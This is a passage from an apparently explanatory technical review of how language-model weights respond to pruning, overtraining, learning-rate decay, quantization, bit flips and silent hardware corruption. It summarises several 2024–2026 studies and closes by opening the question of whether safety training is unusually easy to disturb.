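Scoring parameters separately can also overstate the damage from changing them together. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, removed some blocks from Llama-3-8B, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.54 to 188. When they removed the same blocks and several more, perplexity was only 24.4. This resembles the example with coupling −0.9, where deleting both weights does less harm than deleting one. In the first test, a remaining block may have amplified errors caused by the missing ones.

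Because of such cases, Sieberling and colleagues compare whole compressed models instead of adding up scores. They start with one choice of blocks to remove, make small changes to it, and keep the version whose predictions are closest to the original model's. In one test with 8,008 ways to remove six pairs of neighbouring blocks, the search found the best one after evaluating 56 models. They suggest that this local search works because the separate effects, though not strictly additive, are still a rough guide to the combined effect.

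Searching for the best set of individual weights is much harder, because seven billion weights form about 2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) chooses weights by their joint effect, so it can find pairs that cancel each other, but with so many parameters the selection is difficult even with modern optimisation software. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) makes the calculation manageable by dividing the weights into groups and ignoring every coupling between groups.

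## Does longer training make a model more sensitive?

The couplings between weights keep changing throughout training. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict general text before fine-tuning. Developers have pretrained on more and more text because doing so keeps improving the models. If the extra training also makes the parameters more sensitive, a model may lose some of that improvement when someone changes them.

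In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Jacob Springer and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints to follow instructions, using the same set of conversations each time. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) that worked best on the new task.

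Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on science questions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the losses were small.

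The effect didn't appear in seven-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may not show it at all, or may show it only after training on more data. In OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If the effect depends on that ratio, it would begin in a seven-billion-parameter model at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

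### Why more training can leave a noisy model worse off

The learning rate fell throughout OLMo-1B's training, so its checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of each weight's random starting values, and measured perplexity.

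The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, a pattern called progressive sensitivity. As training continued, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell, because the models were improving faster than the damage from noise was growing, and then rose. With stronger noise, the rise began earlier.

They derive the same curve for a network that multiplies two d × d matrices, with no nonlinear functions, to learn a fixed linear map. Such a network learns the components of the map one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s removes s² from the loss. It also requires larger weights in both matrices, and each matrix multiplies the noise in the other. With noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, this adds 2dσ²s to the average loss, so

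change in average loss = 2dσ²s − s²

Learning a component helps the noisy network only if the component's strength, s, is greater than 2dσ². In an invented example where d is 4, σ is 0.25 and the components have strengths of 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.5.

| Components learned | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise | Damage from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 5.45 | 0.25 |
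| 1 | 1.20 | 2.45 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

The damage to the noisy network grows with every component it learns, but the network keeps improving until it has learned two. If the noise were half as strong, the threshold would be 0.125 and all four components would be worth learning.

Fine-tuning works similarly in this theory. It changes only the components that the network learned in pretraining, so the more of them the network has learned, the more fine-tuning can damage. If the new task differs enough from the old one, further pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned network worse at the old task. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays this, but the network then learns the new task less well.

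In experiments by Springer and colleagues, fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models with longer pretraining. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but sometimes hurt performance on the new task. Even at the learning rate that was best for the new task, long enough pretraining still led to worse perplexity on general text for four of the six datasets.

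### Learning-rate decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, which could make the weights more sensitive. On a parabola with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots and ends further from the bottom than it started. A learning rate of 0.01 keeps training out of valleys with a curvature above 200, while a rate of 0.001 raises the limit to 2,000. In many small networks, sharpness climbs to about this limit and then stays near it. Language models use AdamW and small samples of data, so the exact limit may not apply to them, but lowering the learning rate could still let them settle into sharper valleys.

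In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for rising sensitivity in the released checkpoints of five language models. They added noise with σ = 0.00001 to all the weights and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which was small enough for them to compute the top Hessian eigenvalue directly, the divergence and the eigenvalue rose and fell together.

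Sharpness grew in all five models as the learning rate fell. SmolLM3 (three billion parameters) and Apertus (eight billion) were the most informative because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. If the number of training tokens were the main cause, sharpness should have risen throughout.

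Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned each checkpoint for 500 steps and measured how much accuracy it lost on six tests of general ability. At high fine-tuning learning rates, the accuracy lost by SmolLM3 checkpoints increased sharply at the point in pretraining when the learning rate started to fall.

A more direct test by Rofin and colleagues failed. They continued pretraining a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that using different training data from the original run disturbed it. The first explanation is plausible, since the decay covered only about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in the original run. They accept that their evidence is correlational.

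In the runs of Springer and colleagues, sensitivity grew with the number of tokens, even though every run ended at the same learning rate of zero. This doesn't refute the account above, because they used a cosine schedule, which stretches the decline over the whole run. The learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training, which is less than one billion tokens in the 4-billion-token run and about 26 billion in the 128-billion-token run. The models trained on more text therefore also spent longer at low learning rates, so these runs don't separate the two causes. Sensitivity also grows in the theory of the two matrices, which has no falling learning rate, so decay isn't necessary for that growth, at least in a network that simple.

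### Evidence from rounding

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, come closer to separating them. They used GPTQ to round checkpoints from six families of language models to three or four bits. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They measured the damage as the relative rise in loss. In SmolLM3, the damage grew quickly at the start, stayed nearly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then sharply during a short final phase when the learning rate fell steeply. The OLMo 2 developers also switched to higher-quality data for that phase, so we can't tell from the released checkpoints alone which change was responsible.

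Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a model with 160 million parameters on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At five points, from 12 to 82 billion tokens, they copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero. After this "cooldown", four-bit rounding damaged all the copies to a similar degree, although the amount of text they had trained on varied by a factor of about eight.

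They also re-examined the finding in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that quantization does more harm to models trained on more data. With a cosine learning rate schedule, like the one in that study, they got the same result for models with 70 and 160 million parameters. With a constant learning rate and a late cooldown, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model as training data increased, and it did not grow in the larger one.

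This is good evidence that the schedule caused much of the earlier trend, but it doesn't completely rule out the amount of data as a cause. Some growth remained in the 70-million-parameter model, which gets more tokens per parameter than the 160-million-parameter model in a run of the same length. The 160-million-parameter model was trained on at most about 625 tokens per parameter, while the longest run of a 30-million-parameter model by Springer and colleagues used more than 4,000.

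Direct measurements of curvature also support a role for the learning rate. In the 160-million-parameter model, the trace of the Hessian stayed level while the learning rate was constant and jumped during each cooldown, much as the damage from rounding did. The top eigenvalue also rose sharply during the cooldowns, but it had risen for a while earlier in training too.

Models trained with peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar full-precision losses, but rounding did less harm to the one with the higher rate. Rounding moved the weights further in models trained at higher rates, yet their loss rose less because the loss surface around those weights was flatter. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues varied only the learning rate, so this is stronger evidence of causation than the timing of changes in released checkpoints.

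### Collapse after convergence

Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, argues that the damage from rounding weights begins to rise sharply when a model stops improving, not simply when the learning rate falls. He rounded all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-160M to four bits, with a separate scale for each group of 128 weights. Unlike GPTQ, his method didn't adjust other weights to compensate for the rounding errors, because he wanted to measure the sensitivity that training had produced.

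| Training step | Learning rate, % of peak | Perplexity before rounding | Rise from 4-bit rounding | Rise from 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 57 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% |
| 77,000 | 50 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 16 | 34.9 | 158% | 0.56% |
| 143,000 | 10 | 35.3 | 517% | 0.79% |

Perplexity before rounding was lowest at step 77,000, and soon afterwards the damage from four-bit rounding began to grow much faster. Because the learning rate was still half its peak, Armstrong concludes that the updates after convergence caused the collapse. But the rate had been falling almost since the start, so one run isn't enough to tell whether the cause was convergence or a learning rate that had become low enough. SmolLM3 is also evidence against convergence as a general trigger, since its loss kept falling throughout the learning-rate decay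 while the damage from rounding rose sharply.

Armstrong also continued training from step 70,000 with three random seeds, using the same learning rates and the same 30,000 steps as the original run, but about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million. The four-bit damage reached only 12.3%, compared with 47.0% in the original run, so a falling learning rate alone wasn't enough to reproduce the collapse. This doesn't prove that the amount of text made the difference, because smaller batches also make the updates noisier, and perplexity before rounding rose to 44.0.

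In another version he repeatedly raised the learning rate back to its peak and let it fall again. The damage was worse, at 16.7%. He measured it at the end of one of these cycles, when the rate had just finished falling, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that high learning rates protect a model.

Armstrong's title refers to his claim that four-bit rounding can be catastrophic even at a flat minimum, where the top Hessian eigenvalue is near zero. He reports no curvature measurements for Pythia-160M, so his experiments don't show that this happened in that model. The general claim is sound, because rounding to sixteen values is a much larger change than the Hessian describes. But where Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured curvature, it rose along with the damage.

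Armstrong has more data for his case against outliers. A few extreme weights can stretch the scale of their group, which leaves the other weights further from a permitted value. If such weights were accumulating, the tails of the weight distribution should have kept getting heavier. Armstrong measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and higher when more of the spread comes from extreme values. It rose to 27.9 at step 87,000 and then dropped to 3.3 by the end, while the four-bit damage kept growing. A growing number of extreme weights is therefore unlikely to have caused the later collapse. However, a single kurtosis figure for many weights could miss outliers in a few important groups, and it doesn't measure outliers in the activations.

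Armstrong suggests that the late updates move weights to positions between the sixteen permitted values. He infers this partly from the model's tolerance of eight-bit rounding, but ordinary curvature of the loss would predict about the same tolerance. The permitted values are roughly 17 times closer together with eight bits than with four, so if harm grows with the square of the error, eight-bit rounding should do about 290 times less harm. At the final step, four-bit rounding raised the loss by 1.82 and eight-bit rounding by about 0.008, a ratio of about 230. This comparison is rough because the eight-bit test used one scale for each row of weights. The eight-bit damage also grew sevenfold after step 70,000. Much of the collapse could therefore come from a general rise in sensitivity unrelated to where the permitted values lie.

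### Do basins widen or narrow?

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend. The basin of their 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model gradually widened during pretraining. They suggest that continuing to train a model after its loss has mostly stopped improving could make it more robust to later fine-tuning.

One possible reason for the conflict is that the findings rest on different measures of sensitivity. As a model improves, the right answer may gain a larger lead over the others, so it takes more noise to change the model's choice, even if the same amount of noise now moves the scores further. Suppose that early in training the right one of two answers leads by 1 logit, and a given amount of noise shifts that lead randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. Later the lead is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The chance that noise reverses the choice falls from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in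 32,000, but the average rise in loss grows from 0.009 to 0.013. A pass-or-fail test would show a wider basin, while a test based on perplexity would show greater sensitivity.

This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the other noise tests that Chen and colleagues report for this GPT-2 model use loss. But even for loss, "wider" can mean two things. In the two-matrix example, learning the first two components lowers the noisy network's loss from 5.45 to 1.95, while the amount that noise adds to the loss grows sevenfold. The region where a noisy copy's loss stays below a fixed value therefore gets wider, even though the region where noise adds less than a fixed amount gets narrower. Rescaling a graph can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues rescale each of their landscapes to run from 0 to 1, so if a later checkpoint's loss starts lower and rises to the same high value, an equal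 rise takes up less of the graph.

The studies also differ in how long they trained their models. Chen and colleagues trained for eight times the usual compute-optimal length, or about 160 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues' 30-million-parameter runs ranged from about 130 to more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. The GPT-2 run may therefore have ended on the left side of the U, where noisy copies still improve with more training.

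The size of the noise could matter too. Chen and colleagues used values of σ up to 0.035 on this model, thousands of times larger than the 0.00001 that Rofin and colleagues used. Curvature at the trained weights could increase while the point of collapse moves further away. But noise size alone can't reconcile all the results, because Springer and colleagues also used noise strong enough to reverse the gains from training, and rounding to three or four bits is a large change.

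Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from within one run, before the learning rate had finished falling, while Springer and colleagues compared completed runs. But Rofin and colleagues also used checkpoints from single runs, and they found that sharpness grew. The results most likely differ because Chen and colleagues observed a relatively short run and counted the model's improvement as part of its robustness. Their single small model gives little support for their advice to overtrain, especially since much larger models became more sensitive late in training.

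An experiment that varied the number of tokens and the learning rate separately could settle the question. Researchers would train one model at a constant learning rate from 20 to several thousand tokens per parameter. At regular intervals they would copy it, lower the copy's learning rate to zero over a fixed number of tokens, and keep the original for comparison. They would then add the same noise to every model, at strengths from 0.00001 up to the point where the model collapses, and record loss and pass-or-fail scores before and after.

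If the amount of training matters, the copies should become more sensitive as the token count rises, even though all had the same cooldown. If decay is responsible, each copy should be more sensitive than the model it came from, but later copies should be no worse than earlier ones. If the conflict comes from the measure, the pass-or-fail basin should widen as the token count rises, while noise adds more to the loss of the same models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues have already trained models of nearly this kind, so a first version of the experiment would need only noise tests on their checkpoints. Reaching the token counts at which OLMo-1B got worse would require runs several times longer than theirs.

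## What happens when weights are rounded or corrupted by hardware faults?

Lowering the learning rate late in training makes a model more sensitive to rounding, but the damage also depends on the rounding method. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a weight matrix into blocks, spaces the permitted values evenly over each block's range, and moves every weight to the closest permitted value, so no weight moves more than half the gap between neighbouring values.

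If all the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the sixteen values of a four-bit format are 0.2/15 apart, or about 0.013. If one weight is 2.0 instead, the sixteen values must cover the range from −0.1 to 2.0, so they are 0.14 apart. Each of the other weights then rounds to either −0.1 or 0.04. The outlier keeps its exact value, but the typical error of the other weights grows about tenfold.

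A common variant treats positive and negative values symmetrically. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) store each weight as a whole number times a scale. The scale is the largest absolute weight divided by 127 for eight bits, or by 7 for four bits. The table gives the gap between permitted values in the same example.

| Rounding method | Gap without the outlier | Gap with one weight of 2.0 |
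|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, spread over the block's range | 0.013 | 0.14 |
| 4 bits, symmetric | 0.014 | 0.29 |
| 8 bits, symmetric | 0.0008 | 0.016 |

With symmetric four-bit quantization, the outlier causes every weight smaller than 0.14 in magnitude to round to zero, including all its neighbours. With eight bits, the neighbours keep only about as much precision as four bits would give them without the outlier.

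Smaller blocks limit the harm, because an outlier coarsens the rounding only within its own block. Wang, Larson and colleagues use one scale for a whole matrix, *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses one for each output of a layer, and Armstrong used one for every 128 weights. Smaller blocks also take more memory, because each block needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, and one for every 32 weights adds half a bit.

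Another solution is to leave the outliers out of the rounding. Yu and colleagues found that round-to-nearest works with much larger blocks if the super weight keeps its full precision and the other extreme weights are clipped. Before rounding, AWQ enlarges the weights that multiply large activations and shrinks those activations to match. Doubling a weight and halving its input leaves their product unchanged but halves the effect of the rounding error, as long as the gap between rounding levels stays the same. To cancel earlier rounding errors, GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded. Some newer methods first rotate the activations and weights so that fewer extreme values remain.

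### What eight, four and three bits cost

Rounding to eight bits usually does little damage, even to Pythia-160M, which plain four-bit rounding badly damaged by the end of its training. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) applied a simple eight-bit method to the weights and activations of the down-projections in Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.4% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 84.0% to 82.9% on BoolQ.

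Rounding the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to four bits lowered its score on finance questions by two to six points, depending on the rounding method. At three bits, model size also matters, because rounding with GPTQ raised perplexity by 4% for OPT-175B and by 43% for OPT-1.3B.

### What a flipped bit does

A bit flip changes only one weight, but in bfloat16 it can change that weight enormously if it hits an exponent bit. Call the lowest of the eight exponent bits 0 and the highest 7. Flipping bit j then multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1, a rule that Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, use to analyse training errors. For a weight of 0.02, the possible results are:

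| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 |
| Exponent bit 7 (the highest) | 7 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent bits 6, 5, 4 and 3 | between 10⁻²¹ and 0.00008 |
| Exponent bit 2 | 0.32 |
| Exponent bit 1 | 0.08 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 0.01 |
| Highest digit bit | 0.028 |
| Lowest digit bit | 0.0201 |

Four of the exponent flips shrink the weight almost to zero, which amounts to deleting it. A large model can tolerate this for nearly all of its weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit is far worse, because that bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 1 and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. In the older float16 format, which has only five exponent bits, the same flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536, turning 0.02 into about 1,300.

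Eight-bit integers have no exponent, so flipping one bit cannot change a weight by much more than the largest weight in its block. In a block whose largest weight is 0.1, the stored number for 0.02 is 25. Flipping its highest bit gives −103, which stands for −0.08. An outlier allows larger changes, just as it widens the gaps in rounding. If the block contains a weight of 2.0, the stored number for 0.02 is 1, and the same flip turns it into −127, or −2.0. The scale is also a weak point because it is normally a floating-point number. Liu and Chen note that corrupting one scale changes every weight that uses it.

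### Random flips in a running model

Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters while the models worked on thirteen tasks. The models used float16 and always chose the most probable token, so any change in an answer came from the flip. Each trial flipped a random bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result, and every test item had ten trials. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models for flips that happened while the models were reading the prompt.

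| Task | No flip | Flip in an intermediate result | Flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.3% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% |

Weight flips do more harm than flips in intermediate results in every row. A corrupted weight is used in the calculation for every token, while a corrupted intermediate result belongs to a single token.

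These averages are small because most flips are harmless, but a few do serious damage. When Huang and colleagues flipped only the highest exponent bit of intermediate results in Phi-3.5-mini, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. Flips in any other position left it at 80.5% or more. (They report accuracies as high as 92.9% for those positions, but that is well above the score without any fault, so it is probably an error.) A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in sixteen. If flips in the other fifteen positions did no harm, the average loss would be 21.2/16, or 1.3 points, which matches the loss they measured for random flips.

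That explanation doesn't account for the coding test result. If only one bit in sixteen mattered, flips could remove at most a sixteenth of the score, but weight flips removed a tenth, so other bits must matter when one wrong token can spoil a long answer. Two flips in the same weight also lowered scores more than twice as much as one. Phi-3.5-mini's average over the thirteen tasks was 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% after one flip and 61.9% after two.

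The harm from a bit flip depends on where it occurs. When Huang and colleagues injected faults into the last layer of each model, errors in the down-projection lowered BoolQ accuracy the most, to between 72% and 77%. They argue that a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs concentrates errors, while one with more outputs spreads them out. In a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion parameters, weight flips lowered ARC accuracy by 0.7 points, about half as much as in Phi-3.5-mini, because most experts are inactive for any given token. A flip in the router can do severe damage, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters.

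They rank the formats from most to least robust as quantized integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16, and attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent. Float32 also has eight exponent bits, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the highest one because float32 has twice as many bits in total. In a direct test with faults during the choice of the first answer token, Phi-3.5-mini scored 79.4% on BoolQ in float16 and 81.7% with eight-bit integer down-projections, although rounding had lowered its score without faults.

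### Random flips in an eight-bit model

Liu and Chen tested OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, with eight-bit weights. In each of 500 trials, every weight bit in the linear layers had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Those layers have about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed near its normal level in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst trial.

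To find the cause, they narrowed down the set of flips from some of the collapsed trials and replayed individual ones. Some single flips made the intact model collapse. The damaging flips they traced were all in weights that multiply the same input, channel 706 of a layer near the start of the network. Its activation reaches about 6, while nearby channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip can change an eight-bit weight by only a limited amount, but the large activation makes the resulting error about thirty or more times larger than in a neighbouring channel.

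If flipping a single critical bit caused each of the 26 collapses, roughly 180 of the model's 680 million bits are critical, or about one in four million. Flipping the highest bit of a weight attached to channel 706 can't always cause a collapse. That channel feeds 3,072 weights in the layer, so well over half of the trials should have flipped the highest bit of at least one of them, but only 5% of the trials collapsed.

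The storage format can evidently matter more than the number of faults. A random flip in a float16 model has a one-in-sixteen chance of multiplying a weight by 65,536, while OPT-125M usually survived 200,000 random flips in eight-bit integers. This comparison is rough because the models and tests differ.

### Single flips at sensitive positions

Ruining a model can take far fewer bit flips if they are chosen deliberately than if they are random. Wang and colleagues studied such chosen flips one at a time in eight-bit versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they took 64 bits from each of five existing methods for finding sensitive bits. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions.

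The lists differed greatly in how much damage their bits caused. In Llama-2-7B, 61 of the 64 bits on one list raised perplexity from 8.4 to over 1,000, while none of the bits on another list raised it above 100. Gemma-2-2B was the least affected. Only one list contained any bits that seriously damaged it, and three of those 64 bits halved its accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma has weaker activation outliers, but they didn't test this.

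Llama-2-7B may look more robust than it was, because only one of the 64 bits listed as worst for it halved its accuracy, compared with 62 of 64 for Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1%, so even falling to the level of guessing would not quite halve its accuracy.

Open-ended questions don't have this problem, since guessing scores almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also flipped the same bits in nine models that accept images, each built on one of the three language models. In the three based on Llama-2-7B, all 64 bits from the worst list at least halved accuracy. Sensitive positions can therefore stay sensitive after a language model is trained further to accept images, much as super weights stay in the same place after instruction tuning.

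Some bit flips make a model begin most of its answers with the same token. For 53 of the 64 bits on Llama-2-7B's worst list, the flip did this on more than half of the MMLU questions, and the token was often a line break. At least 14 bits on another list had the same effect but lowered accuracy by less than a tenth, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

### What error-correcting memory can catch

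Error-correcting memory in many servers would repair most random flips in stored weights before they did any harm. It stores a few extra bits with each piece of data to detect changes. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), the most common type can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but it can miss three or more. Huang and colleagues add that some GPUs, and some memory inside the chips, lack full protection.

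More importantly, error-correcting memory can't check whether a calculation was right. If a defective circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong product with extra bits that match it, so it detects no error. When the hardware gives no other sign of the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Such an error can affect a model in use, but its effects last longer in training, where a wrong result can change the weights.

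### How common silent corruption is

Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini (both cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives Meta's rate for all hardware failures as one every 2.78 hours. That is about 470 in 54 days, so silent corruption caused roughly one in eighty. The true share is probably higher, because operators can count only the cases they notice.

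Faulty chips are hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a diagnostic system at ByteDance that has handled 40 incidents. The defects often appeared as the hardware aged. Chips that passed general stress tests often failed on particular training data, so the system reruns the exact workload that went wrong. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a detector that works during training, because existing checks either slowed training too much or weren't accurate enough.

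### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one at the same time. Their software fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines always produced identical results and any difference had to come from a fault.

The errors varied greatly between machines and came in bursts. In the forward pass through the attention layers, the worst machine computed 2.9% of the values incorrectly, while 13 of the 15 computed fewer than 0.002% incorrectly. Some of the wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the gradient at a single training step never differed from the correct one by more than 5.1% of its length.

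During pretraining from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. The errors therefore seem to start the divergence, and ordinary training then enlarges it. One machine made no errors until step 450, after which its weights also drifted away quickly.

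Hardware faults during training can change a model's weights without making it less accurate. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on sets of multiple-choice questions, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On a reading test called CosmosQA, the hardware errors typically changed about 5% of the answers, while shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7%. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every CosmosQA question wrong. Jumps earlier in a run did no lasting harm, because training had time to recover.

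### Which training errors fade

Real faults are hard to control, so Altenbernd and colleagues simulated them by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters in bfloat16. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss.

Errors in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, mostly had no lasting effect. They sometimes made the loss jump, but it returned to its previous level straight away. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did far more damage because they go directly into the weight updates. AdamW also keeps running averages of past gradients, so one bad gradient can distort many later steps.

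Gradient clipping prevents the worst damage by scaling down the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. Without clipping, a single enormous gradient can make AdamW's average of squared gradients infinite. AdamW divides by the square root of this average, so every later update to the affected weights is zero. With clipping, an infinite gradient becomes zero for that one step. But when thousands of GPUs combine their gradients, an infinite value from one can still waste the work of all the others for that step.

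The frequency of the faults determined whether training could recover. Altenbernd and colleagues repeatedly flipped one exponent bit in one backward-pass computation of the smallest model and measured its loss after 1,000 steps:

| How often the fault occurred | Loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.30 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 4.30 |
| Every 100 steps | 4.33 |
| Every 10 steps | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

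In runs of 10,000 steps, faults lasting one to five steps occurred about once every 100 steps, and each set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. Repeating the affected step brought the loss back to normal in models of all three sizes. These fault rates are all far higher than in production.

Xia and colleagues found that forward errors in queries and keys do persist. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models. Errors in attention values and MLP outputs caused the largest immediate jumps in loss, but these faded. Errors in queries and keys barely affected the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Because attention shares always sum to one, a huge error in a query can't produce a huge output. It can only direct attention to the wrong tokens, and the model then learns from that mistake.

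This doesn't necessarily contradict Altenbernd and colleagues, because Xia and colleagues could detect much smaller lasting effects. Xia and colleagues compared the loss with differences of less than 0.0005 between repeated runs, while Altenbernd and colleagues compared it with a variation of 0.006 between random seeds.

They also found that backward errors did similar damage wherever they occurred, which they attribute to the small size of gradients. Smaller numbers have lower exponents, whose influential bits tend more often to be 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 makes the number larger. For example, flipping exponent bit 4 divides a weight of 0.02 by 65,536 but multiplies a gradient of 0.000001 by the same factor.

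### Permanent faults

A worn or defective chip can repeat the same error throughout training. To reproduce this, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded the patterns of wrong values they caused. It then injected those patterns into 7,664 complete training runs of two GPT-2 models, with one faulty GPU out of 16 in each run.

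In most runs, the final perplexity stayed within 1% of the normal value of 28.5. Faults made no measurable difference when they affected up to 1% of training steps, but sometimes did at 5% or more. When a fault affected every step in float16, the median perplexity was 28.6, but one run in twenty ended above 192.

Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs divides an error by 16. This helps with moderate errors but not with infinite ones. Errors in layer outputs, which spread through the network before any averaging, did more damage.

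Tyagi and colleagues rank the formats differently from Huang and colleagues. They call FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format, the most resilient, followed by bfloat16 and then float16. Here are their results for the smaller GPT-2 model:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
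| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Their ranking is based on how widely the final perplexities varied, so it leaves out crashed runs, which have no final perplexity. Counting crashes reverses the order and puts float16 ahead of bfloat16, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bfloat16 and FP8 having a narrower range of values than float16, but bfloat16's range is far wider. A more likely reason is that an error in bfloat16's highest exponent bit can produce numbers so large that later calculations overflow.

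A crash wastes time, but it is easier to notice than slight damage to the weights in a run that finishes. Tyagi and colleagues tested some of the larger GPT-2 models on two language tasks, and even models with nearly normal perplexity scored below the fault-free ones.

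## Is safety training easier to disturb than general ability?

Fine-tuning changes weights to lower the loss on new examples, whereas rounding and hardware faults change them without regard to what the model has learned. Most models that people fine-tune have already had safety training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those refusals while leaving most other abilities in place.

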